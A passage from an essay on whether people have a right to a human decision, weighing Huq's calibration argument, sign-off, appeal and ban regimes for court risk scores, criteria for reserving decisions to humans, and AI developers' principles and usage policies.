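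benjosaur concedes that a different result does not prove that people have lost agency, since two officials might also label the same reply differently. Ministers and judges have always relied on summaries by their staff as well. What matters is whether the decider can go back to the originals and has the time to do it. A program used in every court would also repeat the same omissions everywhere, whereas one clerk's blind spots affect only her own judge.

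### Huq's case against a right to a human decision

Perhaps, then, laws should stop trying to guarantee a human decision. The legal scholar Aziz Huq argues in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that nobody has found a good general justification for such a right. He considers four candidates:

1. **Accuracy.** Machines may make fewer mistakes across a population.
2. **The decision subject's interest in taking part and receiving reasons.** Many human decisions offer her neither, and an automated process could offer both.
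3. **The need for reasoned, individual treatment.** People generalise too, and it is often hard to know how they really reached a decision.
4. **Harm to people other than the decision subject.** This may justify regulating some systems, but not a general right to have a human decide.

Huq proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead, which people could enforce in court. A score is well calibrated in the statistical sense if, for example, 30 of every 100 defendants with a score of 30 per cent miss a court date. Huq's right would cover more than that, including due process, privacy and discrimination.

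Susienka can reply that her argument about bearing moral weight fits none of the four. She also claims the right only for some decisions, so the failure of a general justification does not refute her. Huq could still ask what a defendant gains if the sentence and the reasons are the same either way, as they were for the two men sentenced over a video link.

Calibration concerns groups, which creates a practical difficulty for Huq. A defendant given a 30 per cent risk of missing court may have excellent evidence that he will return, but a system can be perfectly calibrated without taking that evidence into account. The defendant needs a hearing, which Huq would have to provide through the due process part of the right he proposes. Proving that a system is badly calibrated also takes data and a statistician. A right to a human decision is easier to use because anyone can ask to speak to a person,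 though it helps only if that person listens.

### A sign-off, an appeal and a ban

Consider how three legal protections would work in the court that made its risk score binding.

If the court required a judge to sign off every order, the effect would depend on her working conditions. A judge who was too rushed to read the file would take the blame for mistakes without regaining any real control over the decision. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The defendant would gain little except a signature, and the public might wrongly believe that a judge was in charge. If the judge had enough time, the full file and the freedom to refuse, she would have the final say again. The defendant would then have someone who could take responsibility for jailing him, and the public would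 have an official who must answer for it, but the court would save much less time than it had hoped.

If the score stayed binding but each defendant had a right to **appeal** to a judge, the judge would decide fewer cases, and those would not be typical. The defendant would benefit most, because he could choose whether he wanted a human decision. But he would have to know about the right, find help and perhaps wait in jail. If the system wrongly jailed 50 people a year and one in five of them appealed, even a judge who never made a mistake would free only ten. Appeals could also help the public by revealing faults in the system, but only those that harm defendants, since nobody appeals against being wrongly released.

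A **ban** could stop judges from basing any ruling about someone's behaviour on an automated profile, as the French rule for courts does, or it could forbid only decisions made by machine and let judges consult the score. Either would return the final say to the judge and guarantee the defendant a human decision, though not an attentive or fair one. The public would keep the power to judge its members through people it can hold to account, but it would give up whatever the machine did better, such as the large cut in jailing that Kleinberg and colleagues simulated for New York. Defendants would bear much of this loss, so a legislature that banned the system for their sake ought to ask whether they wanted the ban.

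### Which decisions to reserve

No society could afford to give every decision this much protection, so defenders of human decisions need a way to choose. They most often appeal to four criteria: high stakes, irreversibility, the need for moral judgement, and existing duties between the parties, such as those a doctor has to her patient. The criteria often disagree:

| Decision | High stakes | Hard to undo | Needs moral judgement | Existing duties |
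|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflating an airbag | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Paying child benefit after a birth | Sometimes | No | No | Yes |
| Jailing a defendant before trial | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Ending life support | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attacking a person in war | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed |

High stakes alone are a poor reason to require a human in the loop. Deploying an airbag is a life-or-death decision, and nobody wants a person to make it. The more someone stands to lose from a mistake, the more reason she also has to want the most accurate decision, whether a person or a machine makes it.

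Irreversibility has the same drawback, but it helps decide when a person should be involved. An appeal can restore a benefit payment but can't help someone who has already died. If an irreversible decision needs human judgement at all, that judgement must come before the decision is carried out.

The need for moral judgement is the most promising of the four criteria, because it applies to decisions that greater accuracy may not settle. A machine can predict better than a judge whether a defendant will return to court, but it can't be more accurate about how much his children's need for him should count if, as Tasioulas suggests, several answers are acceptable. A legislature can remove some of this judgement by writing a rule, as it does with child benefit, so the criterion applies mainly where people have good reason not to settle the question in advance.

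Susienka gives the most weight to existing duties, which explain why a patient might expect more from her own doctor than from a stranger. But many people consider killing in war the clearest case for a human decision, even though a soldier has no special relationship with the enemy he is about to shoot. Existing duties are therefore better understood as an additional reason for reserving a decision for humans than as a requirement.

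Legislators sometimes avoid these questions by reserving decisions for a profession. California's AB 1979 bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*. Such a rule is easier to apply than a test of moral judgement, but it covers routine choices as well as grave ones. Utah's pilot, in which a program renews common prescriptions, is based on the opposite view, that some medical decisions don't need a professional every time.

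### What developers' rules protect

AI companies also publish rules for how their models should treat people, and these affect many private decisions that no law covers. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells the model to respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives. Claude may voice concerns about a user's choice but should normally go along with it. The constitution also accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, which is close to Dworkin's account of autonomy. For example, someone who asks for computer code may not want to learn how to write it.

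OpenAI's Model Spec states in its 2025 versions that humanity should control how AI is used, and rules out using the company's models to undermine human autonomy. It also tells models that carry out tasks to stay within a scope agreed with the user.

These rules mainly protect the user, who is often the person making the decision. A chatbot could fully respect a landlord's autonomy while helping him reject tenants unfairly. The companies' usage policies do more for the people subject to such decisions. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 forbids customers from automating high-stakes decisions without human review in areas such as housing, employment, credit and law enforcement. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 requires a qualified professional to review certain uses in fields such as law and health care, and bars customers from using its models to decide on parole or sentencing. Where the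 policies rely on human review, they have the same weakness that Green found in government rules, because a tired reviewer can approve whatever the model produces.

The rules also depend on the companies' willingness to keep them. A developer trains its models to follow its published principles but can't guarantee that they always will, and it can rewrite the principles without asking users. It may also face commercial pressure to relax them. Users in Anthropic's own study rated the riskier conversations more favourably, so discouraging unhealthy reliance may make a product less popular. A user who dislikes the result can switch to another chatbot, but a tenant rejected by a landlord's program has no say over which model the landlord uses or which company's rules apply to it.
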